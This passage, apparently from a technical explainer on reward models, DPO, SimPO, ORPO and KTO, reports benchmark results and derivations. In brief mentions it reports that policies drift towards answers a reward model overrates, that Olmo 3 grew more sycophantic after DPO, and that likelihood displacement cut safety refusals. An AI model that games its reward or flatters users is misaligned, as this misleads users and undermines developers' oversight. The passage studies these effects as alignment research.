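A model in training takes up several times as much memory as a frozen one, because training also stores gradients and running averages for every weight. The value model is trained, so dropping it saves more memory than dropping a frozen model of the same size. Developers can free more memory on the training machines by running the reward model on separate ones, or by leaving out the reference model if they don't use a KL penalty.

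Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much reward a policy could possibly gain at a given distance from its starting point. The result follows from the closed form, which can be written as $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$. Averaging both sides over the optimal policy's answers, and then subtracting their average over the reference model's answers, gives

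$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

In the egg example with β = 1, the gain of 0.65 is the sum of the two divergences, 0.32 and 0.33. A developer can estimate the limit before training by sampling answers from the starting model and weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

The team compared the three procedures with this limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO gained considerably less reward at the same distance. In the egg example, best-of-n with four samples has an average reward of 1.53 at a distance of 0.56 nats, where the optimal policy would have 1.55. PPO and GRPO remain attractive because the trained policy generates only one answer per request.

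### How much data the reward model needs

In experiments with simulated labels, fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a reward model almost nothing. Above that level, the quality of the labels has often mattered more than their number. In 2024 Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

| Training set | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
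|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of answers, an order of magnitude fewer than HH-RLHF. Training on HH-RLHF gave better results on ordinary chat, while HelpSteer2's largest lead was on Chat-Hard, which contains answers that are difficult to tell apart.

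The comparison does not completely isolate data quality. The HelpSteer2 model learned five scores by regression, while HH-RLHF contains only pairs, so the form of the labels may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the original HelpSteer also had scores for the same five qualities and came last. HelpSteer had only one rater for each answer, while HelpSteer2 had several, but the two datasets' prompts and answers also differed.

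A later comparison was less favourable to HelpSteer2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on each of the popular open datasets in the same way, using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6, against 68.2 for HelpSteer3 and 68.8 for a version of the AI-labelled UltraFeedback. It still did well on RewardBench, scoring 83.7, so a small, careful dataset can evidently produce good results on one benchmark without covering what the others test. The ranking may also favour AI-labelled data, since most of the benchmarks' labels are synthetic or automatic.

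More data did not help by itself. The best single dataset scored 69.4, and all of them together scored 68.9.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make a large dataset useful by checking its labels. They gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People first verified a small set, for which they had to search the web to check factual claims and run code to test it. The team trained a reward model, looked for verified pairs that it ranked wrongly, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for each mistake. Several language models relabelled these, with human-verified examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the team used automatic checks, including agreement with a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

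The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In experiments with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, but about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model. Those 290,000 pairs came out of a much larger curation effort, so the work involved was greater than their number implies.

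Human guidance accounted for much of the gain. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the full recipe's data scored 83.0. When language models filtered the data without human examples, the score was 74.5, compared with 72.2 for the unchecked data. In a smaller test, human labels raised the score by 3.2 points when annotators had written guidance, search engines and AI assistants, but by 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers.

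Fewer than 20 annotators did this work over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each label cost 10 to 70 cents. Liu and colleagues suggest that others aim for a similar number of human-verified pairs. For the remaining pairs, their budgeting example assumes 5 cents for a machine label guided by human examples and 1 cent for an automatic check.

These are the developer's own results, but an outside benchmark supports them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test because leading models were already scoring near the maximum on the original. A model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model came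 first with 84.1, but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without using a particular letter.

Curation also seems to reduce reward models' bias towards style. RM-Bench includes a hard setting in which the wrong answer has the more appealing format. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork's earlier set of about 80,000 pairs was right only 42.4% of the time in this setting, which is worse than chance. The 8-billion-parameter model from the newer series reached 86.5%. The two have different base models, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

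Some developers train reward models without commissioning labels. *WildReward* (2026) describes models that learn from people's real conversations with chatbots instead of annotated preference pairs. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, on several benchmarks.

### Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

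A reward model's benchmark accuracy is useful only if it predicts the results of optimising against that model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), however, found that among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues found that the answer depends on the procedure. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on the downstream tasks. They also trained the same model with PPO against 17 of the reward models, with a much less orderly outcome. Five of the runs show the pattern:

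| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu and Skywork pairs | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu pairs, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT, pairs with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Skywork pairs only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork pairs | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

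The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within each column. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Training against a very poor reward model made the policy worse, but among reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts, raising accuracy from about 50 to 68 made no difference to the policy's performance. The most accurate reward model overall selected the best answers in best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy in PPO.

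Malik and colleagues attribute this failure to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. It can happen even when the two are closely related, as with Tulu 3 and Llama 8B Instruct, which derive from the same base model. The team recommends applying a leading reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

The mismatch does not always prevent good results, however. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen policy against several reward models, and their Llama-based one worked best. It raised the policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 40.0 to 52.3, while two older and less accurate Skywork models raised it to 45.9 and 49.0. On a Llama policy, the new model raised the average from 33.2 to 40.9, and the weakest of the older ones lowered it to 31.6. In these runs, more accurate reward models produced better policies. The benchmarks mostly measure how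 much a judge likes an answer, whereas Malik and colleagues' tasks include mathematics, coding and factual recall, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Reward models can also differ in ways that accuracy does not reveal. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models produced better policies, but that those with higher RewardBench scores did not always do so. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) compares two training runs that started from the same Qwen3-8B policy and used different reward models with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on science, code and instruction-following tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

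One cause is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy away from the answers the reward model was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out pairs cannot by itself guarantee a good policy. A long PPO run can move the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-16 sampling does, which is consistent with benchmark accuracy being more closely related to best-of-16 results.

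Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, even though mistakes about answers the policy often writes can affect training far more than mistakes about answers it never writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore weights each error by the harm it would do in policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. This measure usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but the relationship could still be weak. The spread of the scores also matters, because a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores them almost identically gives PPO little signal to learn from.

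Even with an accurate reward model, the prompts used in the second stage can make the policy worse at some tasks. Wang and colleagues ran PPO on HelpSteer2's prompts with the reward model that had scored 88.8. The policy's score rose slightly on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.96 to 8.13, but fell from 0.603 to 0.563 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. They suspect that the prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions to preserve the policy's ability to answer them.

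A benchmark is a reasonable way to rule out poor reward models. To choose among good ones, a developer needs to do a short training run with each, using the actual policy and prompts, and judge the results with something other than the reward model.

### Reward models that write their judgements

A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving a score or picking the best answer. This approach needs fewer labels, since a capable language model can judge answers without preference training. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 when prompted to act as a judge, about five points below the best trained reward model.

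Developers who train generative reward models can use more of what raters produce. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds of reward model on the same 40,500 examples from HelpSteer3. The conventional model learned only which answer the rater preferred, while the generative one also learned from the rater's written reasons, which earlier methods ignored. *EnGRICH* (2026) likewise trains its judge on human critiques. The number of examples can therefore stay the same, but each one takes longer because the rater must also write reasons.

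Rubric-based reward models need written criteria for a good answer, either for each prompt or for a whole type of task. A judge model checks whether the answer meets them, so people decide what counts as good instead of comparing answers. Two rubric-based LMUnit models from Contextual AI took second and third place on RewardBench 2, with scores of 82.1 and 80.5.

Written judgements are slower to produce and often coarse. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 tend to give several the same rating, and GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group has the same score. *EnGRICH* avoids this by having the judge compare answers in a tournament, where an answer drops out after two losses. The final ranking sets the rewards, so four answers receive 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, even if they are equally good.

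## Training directly on preference pairs

RLHF uses a reward model only to train the policy. DPO does without one by inverting the closed-form solution for the best policy under a given reward. The inverted formula gives the reward for which a given policy would be best.

### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the closed form and solving for the reward gives, as before,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

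This is no use for scoring a single answer, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is still too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The chosen and rejected answers share a prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

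The last step is to put this difference into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began. In the egg example with β = 1, the optimal policy's implicit rewards for the three answers are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The true rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so each implicit reward is too low by 1.03, which is $\log Z$. The differences between the rewards are still exactly right, and a rater's choices depend only on those differences.

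DPO needs pairs because $\log Z(x)$ cancels only between answers to the same prompt. A single rated answer would leave $\log Z(x)$ in the loss, and answers to two different prompts would leave two different constants. Rafailov and colleagues show that a ranking of several answers to one prompt also works. They also prove that using the policy as its own reward model loses no generality, since under mild assumptions any reward function matches some policy's implicit reward, up to an offset for each prompt.

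### The same loss for two different outcomes

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.474. The last row below has the same margin and loss, although both answers have become far less likely.

| Stage | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Chosen answer's probability |
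|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Unchanged |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 7.4 times higher |
| Both fall | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 148 times lower |

A log-ratio of −5 can come from small changes to each token's probability, because it sums the changes in log-probability over the whole answer. In a 100-token answer, a fall of about 5% in each token's probability is enough.

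The next update does not correct the fall either. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The first factor is a weight that grows when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. The weight depends only on the margin, so it is 0.038 in both of the last two rows. The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, but the two probabilities depend on most of the same parameters, and the answers often share much of their wording. If lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's, the loss can still keep falling.

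### Where the lost probability goes

Training directly on preference pairs can make the chosen answers less likely on average even as the loss improves, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is often harmless. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers became less likely in all their experiments, most steeply when training on stored pairs, but the policies could still improve.

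Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain the probability that the chosen one loses. Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to its simplest form, with one prompt and answers of a single token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs:

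| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

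The first row has the largest fall, but it is harmless because the model still outputs "yes". The dangerous falls occur when the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training on a preference pair moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, as a simplification, that one coordinate measures how negative a word is, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is −1, so the update makes the state less negative. Each step lowers the score of "Never" by 3 units and the score of "No" by 2, which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. After enough steps, "Yes" becomes the most likely answer.

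For longer answers, the similarity of the model's internal states matters too. Razin and colleagues derived a score for it, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the internal states over the chosen and rejected answers,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means more similar answers. To test the score, they trained on sets of 512 pairs, each from a different part of the score range. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure proposed in earlier work, did not predict displacement.

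In safety training, this failure can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. The team sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model was already fairly cautious, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training it to prefer one refusal to another cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model was trained on its own answers, so using a model's own answers does not prevent displacement.

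Two remedies worked. The first was to discard similar pairs. Keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, but displacement returned when the team kept much more than 15% of the data. The second was to add a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen answer's probability. This prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

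Larger models and more distinct answers also help. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that chosen and rejected answers both became less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of samples from the same source. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on pairs that often compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answers, the chosen answers became more likely. Both the model and the type of pairs changed, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. A developer can easily check whether chosen answers are becoming less likely by logging the log-ratios for chosen and rejected answers separately, instead of only their difference.

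### Removing the reference model

DPO compares every probability with the reference model's. Several methods drop that comparison, which saves memory. Dropping it also removes a weakness described by Raheja and Pochhi, who note that the implicit reward is unreliable when the reference model gives an answer very low probability. The memory saving can be small, because the pairs are fixed and a developer can compute the reference probabilities once, before training.

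SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rejected one has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −15. The rejected answer is more likely overall, but the chosen one has the higher average log-probability per token, at −1.0 against −1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the number inside the brackets is 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474. Dividing by length is meant to stop the policy from gaining reward through longer answers.

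ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) does supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the typical probability of a token in the answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. For the same two answers, the typical probabilities are 0.37 and 0.22, the odds ratio is about 2.0, and the comparison adds 0.40λ to the loss. The supervised term rewards the chosen answer's own probability, so ORPO has a built-in defence against displacement. Razin and colleagues left open whether this defence is sufficient.

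In DPO, the reference model provides a baseline, so that training rewards a change in probability and not the probability itself. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −20, and training moves them to −28 and −23, the log-ratios are +2 and −3. The DPO loss falls, although the model is still about 148 times as likely to write the rejected answer. Under SimPO, the pair would still count as wrongly ranked if the two answers were equally long, so its loss is closer to how the model behaves in use.

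The reference model also limits drift. Without it, a policy that minimises the SimPO loss no longer approximates the solution of any KL-penalised objective, so only the learning rate and the length of training restrain it. DPO's restraint is also fairly weak. Raheja and Pochhi point out that its KL constraint holds at the optimum, but not at every step of training. IPO, a variant with a squared loss, trains the policy towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

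Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, give recent evidence of the risk, along with a remedy. Their method has no reference model and adds three losses together:

- An anchor rewards the chosen answer's log-probability, as ordinary fine-tuning does.
- A floor penalises the model when a token in the rejected answer becomes very unlikely. The penalty grows quickly once the token's probability falls below about 29%, because rejected answers also contain correct grammar and sound reasoning.
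- A margin loss separates the two answers, but becomes exactly zero once the chosen one leads by 1.5 in average log-probability per token.

They fine-tuned three base models on a third of UltraFeedback and then ran each preference method on the rest. The two tests are MT-Bench, scored out of 10, and Arena-Hard, a win rate in percent:

| Model and test | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
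| Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SimPO did worse than fine-tuning alone in three of the six comparisons, and on Gemma its Arena-Hard win rate was close to zero. Afanasyev and Iov attribute this to displacement, but they used the same SimPO settings for all three models, and a single poorly suited setting could also cause such a collapse.

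The evidence for the anchor is stronger, because removing it from SLIME on Gemma lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing the floor lowered it less, to 5.74. On Arena-Hard, however, DPO beat SLIME on Llama, and the gap between them on Qwen was well within the margin of error. The models tested are all small, and the training data come from one dataset. SLIME also has seven settings to tune, while DPO has essentially one.

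### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

Neither an anchor nor a floor deals with answers that are in no pair at all. Suppose raters had compared only the first two egg answers, "Until it is done" and "Eight minutes", and that the gap between their rewards is 1. With β = 1, DPO then determines the ratio between the two probabilities and nothing else:

| Policy | "Until it is done" | "Eight minutes" | Third answer | DPO loss | KL from reference |
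|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.361 | 0.589 | 0.05 | Same | 0.21 nats |
| B | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.99 | Same | 1.54 nats |

Policy B almost always gives an answer that no rater judged. If that answer is bad, the pairs contain nothing to correct it. RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty for policy B would be over seven times as large.

Coverage puts a number on how well the data represent what a policy might write. If μ is the distribution that the judged answers came from, a dataset has global coverage when, for some constant $C$ and every policy π,

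$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right] \le C$$

A policy that always gives an answer found once in a thousand samples has a ratio of 1,000. If the answer could never occur in the data, the ratio is infinite. Raheja and Pochhi report an earlier theorem that, to be sure of finding the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need this bound to hold for every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs it only for the best one. Real text has too many possible answers for a dataset to cover every policy.

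Developers usually can't measure their coverage either. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that UltraFeedback's answers came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Some guarantees for improved versions of DPO depend on knowing those probabilities.

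These are worst-case results. Training a network on some answers also changes the probabilities it assigns to similar ones, often usefully, and DPO would hardly work without this effect. Tajwar and colleagues describe it as extrapolation that may produce good or bad answers.

One partial solution keeps the stored pairs but samples fresh answers to calculate a KL penalty. Nobody has to judge those answers, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi call this hybrid method HyPO. Iterative DPO also has fresh answers judged.

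### Stored answers against fresh ones

In an early comparison of offline and online training, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public datasets. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled pairs of answers that the policy generated during training. Both used the IPO loss, so only the source of the answers differed. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The team had tuned the offline runs more thoroughly, which if anything favoured offline training.

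They then tested whether coverage alone explains the gap between online and offline training. If it did, offline training on the answers from an online run should work equally well. But when they shuffled those answers and trained on them, performance hardly improved on most of the datasets. The order mattered, because a policy benefits from judgements of what it is likely to write at that moment. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the answers need not come from the exact current version of the policy. Better answers didn't close the gap either. When a strong, fully trained policy wrote both answers in each pair, the new policy improved only slightly on its starting point.

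The offline policies also told chosen answers from rejected ones with 60–70% accuracy on the training pairs, while the online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better answers. A falling DPO loss or rising accuracy on pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model's writing has improved.

Tajwar and colleagues worked out when fresh answers matter. In one artificial task, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the reference model rarely wrote, and training on fresher answers reached a higher reward. In another, the best answer was of average length, and fresher answers made little difference. When the researchers made the answers in the stored pairs unlike the reference model's, fresher answers helped even more. On the two tasks that required large changes, DPO with fresh answers also learned faster than PPO, though they caution that it won't always do so.

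These experiments used small models and are now over two years old, but later work mostly agrees. *Humanline* summarises research to 2025 as finding that online training can achieve better results but needs more computation and is less stable. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO on stored answers with versions that refreshed the model writing the answers every few steps. All the refreshed versions beat the offline one by a wide margin, both on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Fully online DPO was slightly better than GRPO. On open-ended tasks, refreshing the model only every 100 steps made training unstable.

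The gap between offline and online training may narrow in larger models. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, DPO on stored data scored 23.27 points below online GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.65 points below it at 14 billion. At the smallest size, the offline model did worse than random guessing. DPO and GRPO also use different losses, so stale data may not account for the whole gap.

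*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result. On a set of Danish tasks, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed its score by no more than 0.2 points. The paper attributes this to the reward model being external to the policy. The reward model labelled a fixed set of answers once for offline training, but during online training the policy kept moving towards whatever the reward model overrated. This resembles the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found with PPO. However, the differences are small, and the tasks include language-inference tests, which don't measure the quality of a model's writing.

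Training on newly generated answers helps if the judge remains reliable on them. *Humanline* (2025) reports that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. For most developers, a few rounds of generating and judging new answers are a sensible compromise between one fixed dataset and continuous sampling.

### Pairs in open recipes

Recent open recipes use from thousands to hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. HelpSteer2, with 7,221, and Limite 1B, with about 18,000, are at the low end. Afanasyev and Iov kept roughly 42,000 UltraFeedback pairs after setting a third aside. Olmo 3's pairs include 125,000 that each compare a response from a large Qwen3 model with one from a small Qwen3 model.

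Olmo 3's recipe relies on delta learning, the idea that what the policy learns depends more on the difference between the two answers than on how good the chosen one is. The DPO gradient makes this plausible, since it subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's, and whatever they have in common tends to cancel. If the idea is right, a developer can use chosen answers that are no better than the policy's own, as long as there is a reliable way to generate worse ones to pair with them.

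The evidence partly supports this. Tang and colleagues found little benefit from making both answers high quality, or from a large quality gap alone. Pairs that combined an answer from an early version of the trained policy with one from a much later version worked poorly. Results improved when at least one answer came from the starting model, and pairs of ordinary answers close to that model were hard to beat. A quality gap seems to help most when the policy might write both answers.

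The quality of the chosen answers may matter more in online training. *CroCo* cites a 2025 theoretical result that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which would make their quality decisive.

A deliberately wide gap between the two answers also protects against displacement, because the answers are less alike. But the gap reflects every difference between the models that wrote them, including differences nobody intended to teach. That may be part of the reason Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO, even though no rater had rewarded flattery.

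## Training on binary ratings

DPO cancels the normalising constant $Z(x)$ by subtracting the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so it can't do this with a single rated answer. Methods for binary ratings instead compare each answer's implicit reward with a reference point estimated from other answers in the training data. Training pushes the rewards of good answers above that point and those of bad answers below it.

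### How KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues took the reference point from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In experiments with monetary gambles, people judged outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each additional dollar gained or lost mattered less to them the further they were from that point, and the median person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

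KTO borrows the general shape of this value curve but uses the logistic function, because the original formula made training numerically unstable. If $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \beta z_0)\big] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta z_0 - \hat r(x,y))\big] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

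$\lambda_D$ weights good (desirable) answers and $\lambda_U$ weights bad (undesirable) ones. The reference point $z_0$ is in principle the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers. A good answer therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than a typical answer's.

Sampling from the policy to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, so KTO reuses the answers in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the next prompt's answer and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative. The correctly matched answers would give a worse estimate, because people have often chosen them as clearly good or clearly bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large.

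Suppose a batch has four mismatched pairs with log-ratios of 0.8, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, so $z_0$ is their average, 0.5. With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, an answer with a log-ratio of 2.5 is 0.2 above the reference point, which gives a loss of 0.45 if a user rated it good and 0.55 if they rated it bad. If training then raised every log-ratio by 3, including those of the mismatched pairs, $z_0$ would also rise by 3 and neither loss would change, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answers from the bad ones to reduce the loss.

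The estimate of the reference point $z_0$ is biased because it uses mismatched questions and answers, such as a question about eggs with an answer about tax, which the policy would not write. It is still useful. In a test on UltraFeedback, removing the reference point lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A developer can set $z_0$ to zero if supervised fine-tuning has already used the same good answers, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero.

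KTO uses one reference point for a whole batch, which cannot cancel $\log Z(x)$ because that term differs between prompts. KTO therefore lacks DPO's direct link to the closed-form solution, and its justification depends more on its model of human judgement and on experiments.

### Ignoring the hardest examples

The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so answers far from the reference point hardly affect training. For an answer rated good, the table compares the size of KTO's gradient with that of a logarithmic loss such as DPO's:

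| Implicit reward relative to the reference point | Pull under KTO | Pull under a logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

If an answer rated as good has a very low implicit reward, the rating may be a mistake. A logarithmic loss gives such an example the most weight in the gradient, while KTO gives it almost no weight. But KTO also gives little weight to correctly rated examples that are hard to learn, so it can underfit. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting.

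In the same UltraFeedback test, replacing KTO's curve with a logarithmic one lowered the GSM8K score by 11.0 points and the BIG-Bench Hard score by 9.4. Replacing it with a straight line, which never flattens, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 6.1.

KTO also needs a higher learning rate than DPO, usually two to ten times as high. If the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers both fall, much as in likelihood displacement.

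### Weighting unequal numbers of ratings

Real ratings are rarely half good and half bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

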